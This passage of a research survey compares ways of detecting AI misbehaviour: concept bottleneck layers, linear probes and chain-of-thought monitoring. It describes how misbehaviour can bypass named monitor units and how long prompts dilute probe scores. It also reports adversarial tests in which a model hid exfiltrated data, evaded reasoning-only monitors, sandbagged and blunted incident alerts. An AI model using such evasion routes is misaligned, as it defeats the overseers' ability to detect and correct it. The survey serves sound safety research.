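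Kutsyk and Zieliński also retrained Split Personality Training for Qwen3-14B on its public data and applied it to the model that switches to French. An automated judge found a match for 44 of 100 questions, but none of the matching text mentioned French or France. Many of the reviews were vague confessions of hidden behaviour patterns, which the judge had accepted too readily. When only matches that mentioned French or France were counted, SAR's total fell from 90 to 85.

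This test differs from the one in which Split Personality Training reached 96%, so it does not overturn that result. The questions were general ones about the model's behaviour and did not contain the trigger for French, so an adapter trained to review answers had to report a dormant habit that the answers did not show. The result does suggest that other models may not list their biases in an empty conversation as readily as the organism did.

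## Bottleneck layers with named concepts

A detection adapter has to find signs of a fault in activations that weren't organised to reveal them. A concept bottleneck organises activations in advance by giving each named concept its own unit. If the model could deceive a user only by activating a unit called "deception", a monitor could just read that unit. In practice, information in a language model can also reach the output through a channel of unnamed units.

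### From input to concepts to output

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models for classification in 2020. A model that identifies birds, for example, first scores a photograph for features such as wing colour and bill shape, then predicts the species from those scores alone:

c = φ(x), then y = ψ(c)

Here x is the photograph, c the list of concept scores and y the species. The training photographs need labels for both the features and the species. Joint training fits the two steps together by minimising

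L_task + β L_concept

where L_task is the error in the species, L_concept is the error in the concept scores, and β sets the balance. Because the species error also adjusts φ, the scores can pick up extra clues about the species. Separate training prevents this by fitting φ only to the concept labels and ψ only to the correct concepts. The drawback comes in deployment, when ψ has to work from predicted scores containing mistakes it never met in training.

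### An additive concept layer in Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues built this idea into Steerling-8B, which writes text by filling in blocks of 64 masked tokens. Its concept module sits between the last transformer block and the layer that scores the vocabulary. The module splits the final activation h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The named part is k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …, where kᵢ is a score between 0 and 1 for concept i and Kᵢ is a learned vector for that concept. There are 33,732 named concepts. The part û has the same form but uses 101,196 units that receive no labels in training, and ε is whatever remains. Since the vocabulary layer is linear, the score (logit) of a word y with output weights W_y is also a sum:

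logit of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Concept i adds exactly kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) to the word's logit. If its score kᵢ is 0.5 and Kᵢ·W_y is 4, it adds 2. The formula does not explain how the model arrived at kᵢ, which depends on everything the transformer computed beforehand.

Because ε is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to h. The module therefore labels the contents of h without changing them, and deleting it after training would not change the text the model writes. An engineer can still change the output by editing one concept's score, but only by holding the other parts at their old values.

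The training pushes the model to rely on its concepts. Madsen and colleagues randomly dropped parts of the remainder, ε, and mixed the joint and separate approaches by sometimes replacing the predicted concepts with the correct ones. They made this replacement at every step early on, half the time by the end of the main run, and never by the end of a shorter final stage. When they removed ε altogether from a smaller model, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell from about 36% to 31%, so they kept ε.

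The concept names came from the training data. A language model tagged 44 million passages, and clustering reduced 14 million distinct tags to about 33,600 topics. The researchers added roughly 80 labels for tone, 38 for demographic references and 8 for alignment. A smaller model then labelled the training corpus passage by passage.

A passage label does not identify the tokens that express the concept, so training combines the scores of the tokens the model is predicting:

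passage score = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

where the subscripts now refer to tokens. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.93, so one clear token is enough. A monitor could use the same rule, but small scores accumulate. A passage of 150 tokens with a score of 0.01 each would reach 0.78.

### What the layer costs and how well it detects concepts

Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, followed by 150 billion more with extra mathematics and code. The concept module makes up about 4% of its parameters. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 27.9% to 55.4% for five other models.

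These comparisons mix the module's effect with differences in data, compute and training method. Madsen and colleagues ran a cleaner test on smaller models, training them with and without the module on the same data over a thousandfold range of compute. They found no sign that the disadvantage of adding the module grows with scale. However, the concept library makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which exaggerates the disadvantage there and makes the improvement with scale look steeper.

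They track four measures of the concept layer:

| Measure | Main training | After extra 150 billion tokens | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (error in predicted labels; lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between named and unnamed parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Share of the logit from named and unnamed units together | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
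| Match between a concept's name and the words it promotes (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Concept loss is the only one that measures detection, but a low value is weak evidence of good detection because the loss averages over all 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given passage. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each held-out passage. A detector that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022, which also rounds to 0.002. Recall and false-positive rates for individual concepts would be much more useful to someone building a monitor.

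The share of the logit counts the unnamed units as part of the concept module, so it does not measure named coverage either. A model could score 0.89 while using the named concepts very little. The rise in dependence after instruction training is also a concern, because it means the named and unnamed parts overlap more in the version that a company would deploy.

### Concept readouts at several layers

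Steerling's module reads only the end of the network. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) attaches a small readout to each of several layers of an existing model. The layers still pass their full activations to one another, but the final classifier receives only the readouts' concept scores.

At each token, a readout compresses the activation h and expands it into a list of raw concept values r. A gate then scales each value:

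c = σ((W_g r + b_g)/τ) ⊙ r

The temperature τ controls how sharply the gates open and close. The system takes a weighted average of c over the tokens in each layer, then another over the layers, with separate layer weights for each possible label. A linear classifier takes the result as input. Training includes penalties for using many concepts and for duplicating them.

These concepts get their names only after training. Two language models each propose a name for every unit, based on the phrases and examples that activate it most strongly, and a third chooses between the two names. The names are therefore guesses about what the units learned, whereas Steerling's names are training targets.

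Ranjbar and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. They also set the ten or so concept values that most supported an answer to zero, and compared the effect with removing the same number at random:

| Task | Score without concepts | Score with concepts | Fall in probability, supporting concepts removed | Fall in probability, random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in short comments (average F1 over 28 labels) | 0.523 | 0.459 | 0.283 | 0.001 |
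| Toxic comments (F1 on the main label) | 0.716 | 0.708 | 0.347 | 0.003 |
| News topics (accuracy) | 94.8% | 94.4% | 0.396 | 0.001 |
| Missing verbs (accuracy) | 52.7% | 50.8% | 0.316 | 0.004 |

Performance fell most on emotions, particularly rare ones. The researchers recovered much of the loss, raising F1 to 0.509, by first training the underlying model on the task, then freezing it and adding the concept readouts.

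Toxicity detection is the task closest to a monitor's job. The concept model had an AUROC of 0.971 on the main toxicity label, compared with 0.973 for the ordinary classifier, so its concepts preserved nearly all the information the task needed. These figures measure the classifier's final answer rather than any single named unit. People wrote the comments, so the results show that a concept-based classifier can recognise toxic text, which is easier than catching a model that is hiding what it is doing.

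The removal test shows that the classifier uses its highest-ranked concepts, but not that those concepts are named correctly. On the emotion task, removal caused an even larger fall (0.371) in a control model trained without the concept penalties, although that model's units overlapped more. In the toxicity model, ten units accounted for 96% of the concept activity, so random removal would usually affect units that were almost inactive.

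Toxicity classifiers often react to the mere mention of a social group. To reduce this effect, Ranjbar and colleagues froze the trained model and learned a small set of multipliers for its concept values. Swapping one group's name for another in a comment then changed the toxicity logit by 0.236 on average, down from 0.448. The main F1 score fell slightly, from 0.708 to 0.698. A developer could use the same method to correct a known source of false alarms without retraining the whole monitor.

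### A bottleneck in a separate interpreter

A developer can also put the bottleneck outside the model. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) leaves Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unchanged and trains an encoder and a decoder to interpret it. The encoder reads the activations at layer 15 and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts at each token. The decoder, a copy of Llama with a LoRA adapter, uses only those concepts to answer questions about the model in plain language. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, the concepts it keeps have to be useful for many questions.

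Training starts with ordinary web text. The encoder reads Llama's activations on 16 tokens, and the decoder predicts the next 16. This needs no labels for concepts or behaviour. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what the model has assumed about a user, such as whether the user is married. On questions about age and gender, which were left out of that training, the decoder eventually did about as well as a similar decoder that could read the full activations. But the bottleneck reduced performance on some harder tasks.

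The short list of concepts lets a reviewer check which concepts the decoder's answer was based on. In one example, Llama's refusal of a harmful request gave the user's safety as the reason, while the decoder's explanation gave legal liability. Concepts labelled as related to liability were active, which supports the decoder's explanation. Huang and colleagues treat such uses as speculative.

Another example shows the limits of relying on labels. The decoder had to determine whether Llama assumed a user was male. The relevant concepts were labelled "Jeff" and "Luis", names unrelated to the conversation. The decoder could learn what these concepts meant in combination, but a monitor searching for a concept called "male user" would have found nothing.

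This bottleneck limits the information available to the interpreter but not to Llama, which can still act on anything that the encoder leaves out of its 16 concepts. The advantage of this design is that the interpreter cannot damage Llama's answers, and developers can replace it without retraining Llama.

### When a unit carries more than its label

A unit can predict its concept perfectly and still carry other information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a unit for "red wings" scores 0.91 for one species of red-winged bird and 0.97 for another. Both scores correctly indicate red wings, but the next layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the training objective, which requires each unit to contain its concept but doesn't stop it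 from containing other information. In the extreme case, a single unit could encode the whole input.

Their remedy, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, also works in the other direction by predicting each unit's value from its concept label. Anything in the unit that the label cannot predict is then a source of error, which training penalises. For unit zⱼ and concept cⱼ, the penalty is

γ · D_KL(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ))

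The first distribution describes the unit's value given the full input, and the second describes its value given only the label. D_KL is the KL divergence of the first from the second, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is an information bottleneck, a training term that removes information the representation does not need. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when absent, and the penalty reduces to the squared distance from the target. Adding random noise to the unit also makes small differences in its value harder to use.

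Almudévar and colleagues tested this on five image datasets. They measured leakage as the percentage by which the units reduced uncertainty about unlabelled features, beyond what the concept labels already revealed.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary bottleneck | Leakage, weak penalty | Leakage, strong penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary bottleneck | Task accuracy, weak penalty | Task accuracy, strong penalty |
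|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (object shapes) | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (object shapes) | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| CUB (bird species) | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

The most revealing result is on MPI3D, where the task was to name an object's shape but the concepts described other features of the image. Models that had to rely on the concept predictions themselves got only about 24% right. The ordinary bottleneck reached 99.9%, so most of its success came from information that its concept labels did not describe. It also predicted every concept with 100% accuracy, so checking those predictions would not have exposed the problem.

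The remedy worked well on simple computer-generated scenes, but on the photographs in CIFAR-10 a strong penalty removed only about a twentieth of the leakage. Language is at least as varied as photographs, so the CIFAR-10 result is probably the better guide to language models. Leakage is also difficult to measure outside an experiment, because a developer cannot test for unlabelled features. Almudévar and colleagues suggest checking whether units are more strongly related to one another than their concepts are. Across the five datasets, this measure had rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.90 with leakage.

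In a monitor, leakage mainly makes it less clear what an alarm means. A "deception" unit that also carries information about fiction might fire on a novelist's draft. Leakage can also hide a signal in variations too small to cross the alarm threshold. Removing leakage would limit each named unit to its own concept, but the language model's other information would still have to go somewhere. Almudévar and colleagues suggest an extra, unnamed variable for this information, but signals that lead to misbehaviour could also pass through it.

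### How misbehaviour can bypass a named unit

A hypothetical coding agent has to choose between an honest test and one that always passes. Its concept layer has the same form as Steerling's and includes a unit called "cheating on tests". The difference between the two options' logits determines the choice. When the unit is fully on, it adds 4 to that difference in favour of cheating.

| Situation | Score of the named unit | Named contribution | Unnamed contribution | Remainder | Total in favour of cheating |
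|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar way to cheat | 0.90 | 3.60 | −1.00 | −0.50 | 2.10 |
| A new way to cheat | 0.02 | 0.08 | 2.52 | −0.50 | 2.10 |

With only two options, a total of 2.10 gives a probability of σ(2.10), or 89%, that the agent cheats. The probability is the same in both rows, but an alarm set at 0.5 on the named unit goes off only for the familiar method. The attribution is exact in both rows, and in the second it assigns the decision to unnamed units.

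The combined share of the decision that comes from named and unnamed units would not reveal the problem. In the second row, that share is (0.08 + 2.52)/(0.08 + 2.52 + 0.50), or 84%, using absolute values as Madsen and colleagues do. Most of the decision passes through the concept module even though the unit that the monitor reads is barely active.

Gaps in the labels could produce this pattern in Steerling. If the labelling model overlooks a case of cheating in the training text, the concept loss trains the named unit for cheating to stay low. A second loss trains the unnamed units to represent whatever remains of h after subtracting the labelled concepts, which now includes the information about cheating. Such gaps are likely because the labels are noisy. An automated judge gave them an average relevance score of 2.94 out of 5 on held-out passages.

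A monitor could raise an alarm whenever the unnamed part is large, but the model also uses that part for ordinary text. A developer could instead fit a classifier to the unnamed units using examples of cheating. That might work well, but the classifier would be a linear probe, and detection would no longer rely on the named concepts.

### Steering and attribution as evidence of detection

Steering, which adds a concept's vector to the model's activations, can change what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues tested it on 72 randomly chosen concepts. An automated judge gave each output two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for the quality of the writing. After the main training run, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. The extra training raised the steering scores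 to 1.25 and 1.06.

A monitor instead needs the unit to switch on whenever the behaviour occurs, even when the model reaches that behaviour by another route. In Wu and colleagues' work on single-direction detectors, linear probes detected concepts well but steered badly, which shows that a method can be good at detection without being good at steering.

One steering result is direct evidence of weak detection. After the main training run, about a third of concepts never became active at any steering strength, even though Madsen and colleagues were adding the concept's own vector. They fixed this by training units to respond to the added vector, but the improvement doesn't show that the units respond when a concept arises naturally.

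Attribution is also limited because Steerling's formula accounts for the next token but not for the information that attention carries between tokens in the layers before the concept module. A model could form a plan at one token and act on it many tokens later. If the plan didn't affect the words in between, the module might show no sign of it until the model acted. Readouts at earlier layers are more likely to detect such a plan, though it may not pass through them.

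In their removal tests on toxicity, Ranjbar and colleagues used only comments the model had correctly identified as toxic. The tests show what supported those detections, but a safety team would most want to know about the toxic comments the model missed.

The labels may also be unsuited to monitoring behaviour. Steerling's alignment labels record which categories are relevant to a passage, so a news report about fraud and an attempt to commit fraud would both count as relevant to fraud. A unit trained on such labels would tend to detect the subject rather than the conduct. It could therefore miss an agent that falsifies a result without mentioning fraud.

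Huang and colleagues tested the Predictive Concept Decoder on tasks closer to a monitor's job. They report that it detects jailbreaks and reveals when a model has used a secret hint without admitting it. These results support reading a model's activations through a sparse list of concepts, but they do not show that building named concepts into the model itself would improve detection, because Llama had no built-in concepts.

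Madsen and colleagues suggest that developers could use concept layers to monitor agents as they work, and could also reward models for using particular concepts. The second use would put training pressure on the same units that a monitor reads. Before doing either, a developer could collect agent transcripts with known cases of cheating and compare the named unit with linear probes on h and on the unnamed units, all at the same false-positive rate. If the probe on h caught many cases that the named unit missed, the probe should raise the alarm, though the names could still help a reviewer understand it.

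## Linear probes and chain-of-thought monitoring

Training a monitoring module into a model is worthwhile only if it detects misbehaviour better than monitors that leave the model unchanged. Linear probes are hard to outperform. Google uses them in public versions of Gemini, and Anthropic has run them on its production traffic. For Obeso and colleagues' hallucination detector, a plain linear probe came within 0.038 AUROC of the version with trained adapters. Chain-of-thought monitoring also leaves the model unchanged, and it doesn't need access to activations.

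### How probes combine token scores

A pooling rule combines a probe's raw token scores, sⱼ = w·hⱼ + b, into one score for the whole text. Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 tokens that score 4 each, and every other token in the prompt scores −1:

| Pooling rule | Score of a 150-token prompt | Score of a 900,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.67 | −1.00 |
| Attention-weighted average | 3.98 | −0.89 |
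| Highest exponential moving average | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens in a row | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Highest single token | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The attention-weighted average is

Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)sⱼ / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

where the probe learns to give important tokens a high aⱼ. The table assumes that aⱼ is 6 for harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, so each harmful token counts about 400 times as much as a harmless one. In the long prompt, the harmless tokens still outweigh the 50 harmful ones. The exponential moving average is

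eⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)eⱼ₋₁

With α = 0.5, each new token supplies half of the average, and the influence of older tokens fades quickly.

Rules that keep only the highest value avoid this dilution, but they raise more false alarms on long texts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, the single-token rule has a 0.015% chance of flagging a harmless 150-token prompt and a 59% chance of flagging one with 900,000 tokens. Averaging over ten tokens reduces this risk.

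Pooling also affects training, because an exchange labelled harmful often begins with harmless text. An ordinary loss would penalise the probe for giving that opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues instead minimise

Σₜ wₜ BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ/τ)

where y is the label, z̄ₜ is the average raw score over the 16 tokens ending at t, and τ is 1. If the opening scores −4 and a later passage scores 4, a token in the opening gets about 1/3,000 of the weight of a token in the passage. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the penalty on the highest-scoring tokens, which are the ones that might cause a false alarm. Leaving out either the weighting or the 16-token average let more jailbreaks through, and so did reading fewer layers of the model.

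### Why probes trained on short prompts miss long ones

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short. The long test prompts contained entire code repositories, with the harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. Harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error on all tests |
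|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

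The linear probe that averages over tokens missed almost every long attack, as expected if averaging dilutes the signal. Taking the highest moving average fixed that, but the probe then flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but at 22 times the training cost. Switching to the highest 10-token average worked almost as well and needed only short training prompts. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs, found another design with a weighted error of 2.5%. The better probes are small neural networks that transform each activation before scoring it, so the results do not show that a strictly linear probe can handle long prompts.

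A probe can score well in the last column and still fail badly on some attacks. The ordinary attention probe scored 3.5% while missing 88% of long attacks. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This suits a service where attacks are rare, but an attacker who knew that the probe missed long attacks could add a lot of code to every request.

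### Probes compared with fine-tuned classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues compared a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two separate language models fine-tuned to detect jailbreaks. They trained the larger from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller from an internal model about a third of that size. They set all three to the same 0.1% refusal rate on ordinary conversations. The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

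The probe let fewer attacks succeed than the smaller classifier and nearly matched the larger one. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used activations from every layer. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

The 7,000 exchanges were a fixed set, so none of the attacks could adapt to the probe. Cunningham and colleagues also tested their complete system against people who could keep trying. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on roughly 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, which the researchers define as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. An earlier system without probes had five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 on average, so finding one could easily be luck. There is better evidence that the probe gives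 similar protection with much less computation.

### Detecting reward hacking during generation

A jailbreak monitor screens for dangerous subjects, which are often recognisable from the vocabulary. Reward hacking is harder to detect, because an answer that exploits a grading rule may look like ordinary helpfulness. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested whether activations reveal reward hacking in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

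For each model, they trained one LoRA adapter on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They recorded residual-stream activations at several layers, passed them through sparse autoencoders, and fitted a logistic regression at each layer to tell the two adapters apart. The monitor averages the resulting probabilities over tokens and layers and raises an alarm at 0.5. They then tested it on new adapters trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data, with GPT-4o's judgement of each answer as the correct label. They report F1 scores:

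| Share of reward-hacking examples in training | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

As with *PreAct-Bench*, a high F1 is weak evidence on its own. If 80% of an adapter's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.89.

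The training labels are also a problem because they record which adapter was running, not whether a particular answer exploited its reward. The monitor may therefore detect fine-tuning on reward hacking and give a high score even to the model's honest answers. It would still help a company screen adapters, but it would be less useful for deciding which answers to block.

When the models reasoned in writing, Llama's scores were highest at the start and then declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Averaging scores over the whole reasoning would weaken both signals, and checking only the opening would work badly for Qwen.

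### When reasoning has to appear in text

Every token passes through a fixed number of blocks. Later tokens can use the results through attention, but the result of a late block can return to an early one only through a token the model writes. If a task needs more successive steps than the blocks can perform, the model must therefore write down intermediate results, which a monitor can read. Simpler tasks don't require written reasoning.

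Models can do a growing range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a large increase in what the model can do with its reasoning switched off. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can handle this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. The greatest risk for a monitor is thus misbehaviour that takes little thought, such as deliberately giving a wrong answer in a test.

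*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines open-weight models that received misleading hints. It reports that a monitor reading only the final answer would miss 55.4% of the cases where the private reasoning admits the hint's influence, and more than 90% of them for two of the models. In 11.8% of cases, the model did not acknowledge the hint at all, and the paper suggests that detecting these may require reading activations.

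### How researchers measure monitorability

Chain-of-thought monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can work out a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. The most widely used tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets to the public. The tests are of three kinds:

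- In an intervention test, researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must say whether the change influenced the answer.
- A process test uses problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor must predict something that researchers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

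Intervention tests are the hardest to score, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, set out the calculation and its limits. Let p₁ be the rate of the target answer with the hint and p₀ the rate without it. At least a fraction

R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

of the target answers given with the hint must be due to it. If the monitor flags a fraction T of all these target answers, the standard measure of recall is T/R, with a maximum of 1. The overall score, called g-mean², multiplies this recall by √(N₁N₀), where N₁ is the share of unaffected cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone with the hint present, and N₀ is the same share without it.

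Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, and the monitor flags 60% of the hinted answers. Then R is 0.75 and the standard recall is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. This assumes that the monitor flagged only answers that the hint caused. In the worst case, it also flagged all of the other 25%, and the recall is (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.47. Fu and colleagues prove that the true recall on answers caused by the hint must lie between these two values. The standard measure is therefore the highest recall consistent with the data. An October 2026 research note by some of the suite's developers derives equivalent limits.

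Sampling noise can also inflate a model's score. If researchers select the hints that appeared to change its answers and then score the model on those same answers, they favour effects that chance has exaggerated. The public code avoids this by using one set of responses to select hints and another for scoring. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows this procedure, using 30 responses with each change and 30 without. On the process tests and one test of cheating, it finds Beam about as monitorable as GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size.

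In the original experiments, longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only the model's actions. However, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds that Google's DiffusionGemma and Gemma are about equally monitorable, even though DiffusionGemma writes less reasoning on every test.

### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

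OpenAI ran the same kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It gave monitors the reasoning alone, the actions alone, or everything, and compared the results with those for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors given only the reasoning did worse on Astra for most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and more often wrote almost nothing.

The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, but it remained in two of the tests. In these, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. No instruction to the monitor would help much here, because the evidence is missing from the text.

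Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra was less skilled at hiding information. In a test where the models had to smuggle out confidential figures, Astra usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image captions.

Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow odd instructions as they reasoned, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time when the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. This control is a warning sign, but it does not measure how much monitorability a model has lost. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) finds that, across 12 models, the relationship between control and monitorability varies with the kind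 of instruction and test.

OpenAI tested evasion directly by telling models to sabotage its systems during a coding task and hide what they were doing. It removed these instructions from what the monitors saw. Astra was substantially better than Sol at getting past a monitor that read only the reasoning. It almost never got past a monitor that saw everything and that OpenAI had designed for high recall. It sometimes kept OpenAI's production system from giving an incident the priority that alerts the security team. When told to underperform in tests, Astra could also evade monitors designed to detect underperformance.

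These were adversarial tests, and they do not show that Astra evades monitors of its own accord. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Weaker detection may explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it, because severe actions such as deleting data are usually visible without the model's reasoning. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring.

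### Training models to write more informative reasoning

Fu and colleagues try to improve monitorability through training, which makes their work the textual counterpart of building a module into the model. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ by one addition: relevant evidence, a suggested answer, pressure to underperform in a test, or an incentive to deceive. The model should learn to describe how the addition affected its decision. They compare three methods:

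- In supervised fine-tuning, a copy of the model receives private instructions to explain how it uses or rejects the addition. The model then learns to imitate the copy's responses without seeing those instructions.
- In reinforcement learning, the model earns 4 points if it does what the addition encourages and its reasoning attributes this to the addition. It loses 2 points if only one of these holds and scores 0 if neither does.
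- In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes its own reasoning, and a frozen copy predicts each token once with private instructions and once without. The model learns to match a mixture of the two sets of predictions. This method trains only the reasoning, not the final answer.

The researchers tested three models on 12 tasks from a separate benchmark. The table gives the range from the worst-case to the most favourable score, on a scale of 0 to 100, with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor. Each score is the recall on target answers multiplied by N₁.

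| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.4–75.9 | 78.2–83.0 | 83.1–83.8 | 72.9–82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.3–73.5 | 72.3–75.5 | 68.4–74.3 | 70.3–74.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 36.6–45.8 | 50.6–65.3 | 61.6–76.3 | 45.8–57.2 |

If a range lies wholly above the original one, the combined score has improved, barring sampling error. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning achieve this for Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral. For Qwen3.5-9B, every range overlaps with the original, so the true score may not have risen. With two other monitors included, the most favourable score rose in all 27 comparisons and the worst-case score in 26, which suggests that the models did not learn only to satisfy one monitor.

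In one example, the prompt pressured Qwen3.5-9B to promote a data-collecting app as protecting users' privacy. The original model's reasoning rejected putting downloads ahead of honesty, but its answer still promoted privacy. Two monitors missed the pressure's influence in all four of their readings, and the third detected it once. After any of the three kinds of training, the model's reasoning linked its answer to the pressure, and all the monitors detected the influence every time.

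The reinforcement learning rewards have the side effect of favouring open misbehaviour over good behaviour. On the deception tasks, a model that admits it is giving in to the incentive and then lies earns 4 points, while one that stays honest and shows no sign of giving in earns 0. A developer would need to correct this and check whether the trained model gives in more often. Self-distillation avoids rewarding the answer, but its improvements were mostly smaller.

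The researchers did not test how the trained models behave when told to hide their reasoning or avoid a monitor. They also note that better scores do not prove that the reasoning faithfully describes the model's computation.

### Monitoring models that reason without text

Some experimental models use latent chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model feeds an activation vector back in as its next input instead of choosing a token. This takes fewer steps but leaves no written reasoning to read. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared monitors on versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that answered directly, reasoned in text, or reasoned in one of two latent forms, CODI and SIM-CoT.

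Each question came with a hint containing the correct answer. The monitor had to detect whether the model gave that answer only because of the hint, so checking whether the answer matched the hint was not enough. The researchers first trained the models to rely on hints, because some models otherwise ignored them. They then fitted activation probes to the answer tokens and fine-tuned language models to judge the visible text. The table gives AUROC on datasets that the monitors had not seen, with the change from the original datasets in brackets.

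| How the model reasons | Mathematics, probe | Mathematics, text monitor | Common sense, probe | Common sense, text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0.90 (−0.01) | 0.87 (0.00) | 0.88 (−0.06) | 0.67 (−0.04) |
| In text | 0.91 (0.00) | 0.89 (−0.03) | 0.76 (−0.05) | 0.64 (−0.04) |
| Latent, CODI | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.81 (0.00) | 0.74 (−0.17) | 0.64 (−0.14) |
| Latent, SIM-CoT | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.78 (−0.03) | 0.53 (−0.25) | 0.62 (−0.17) |

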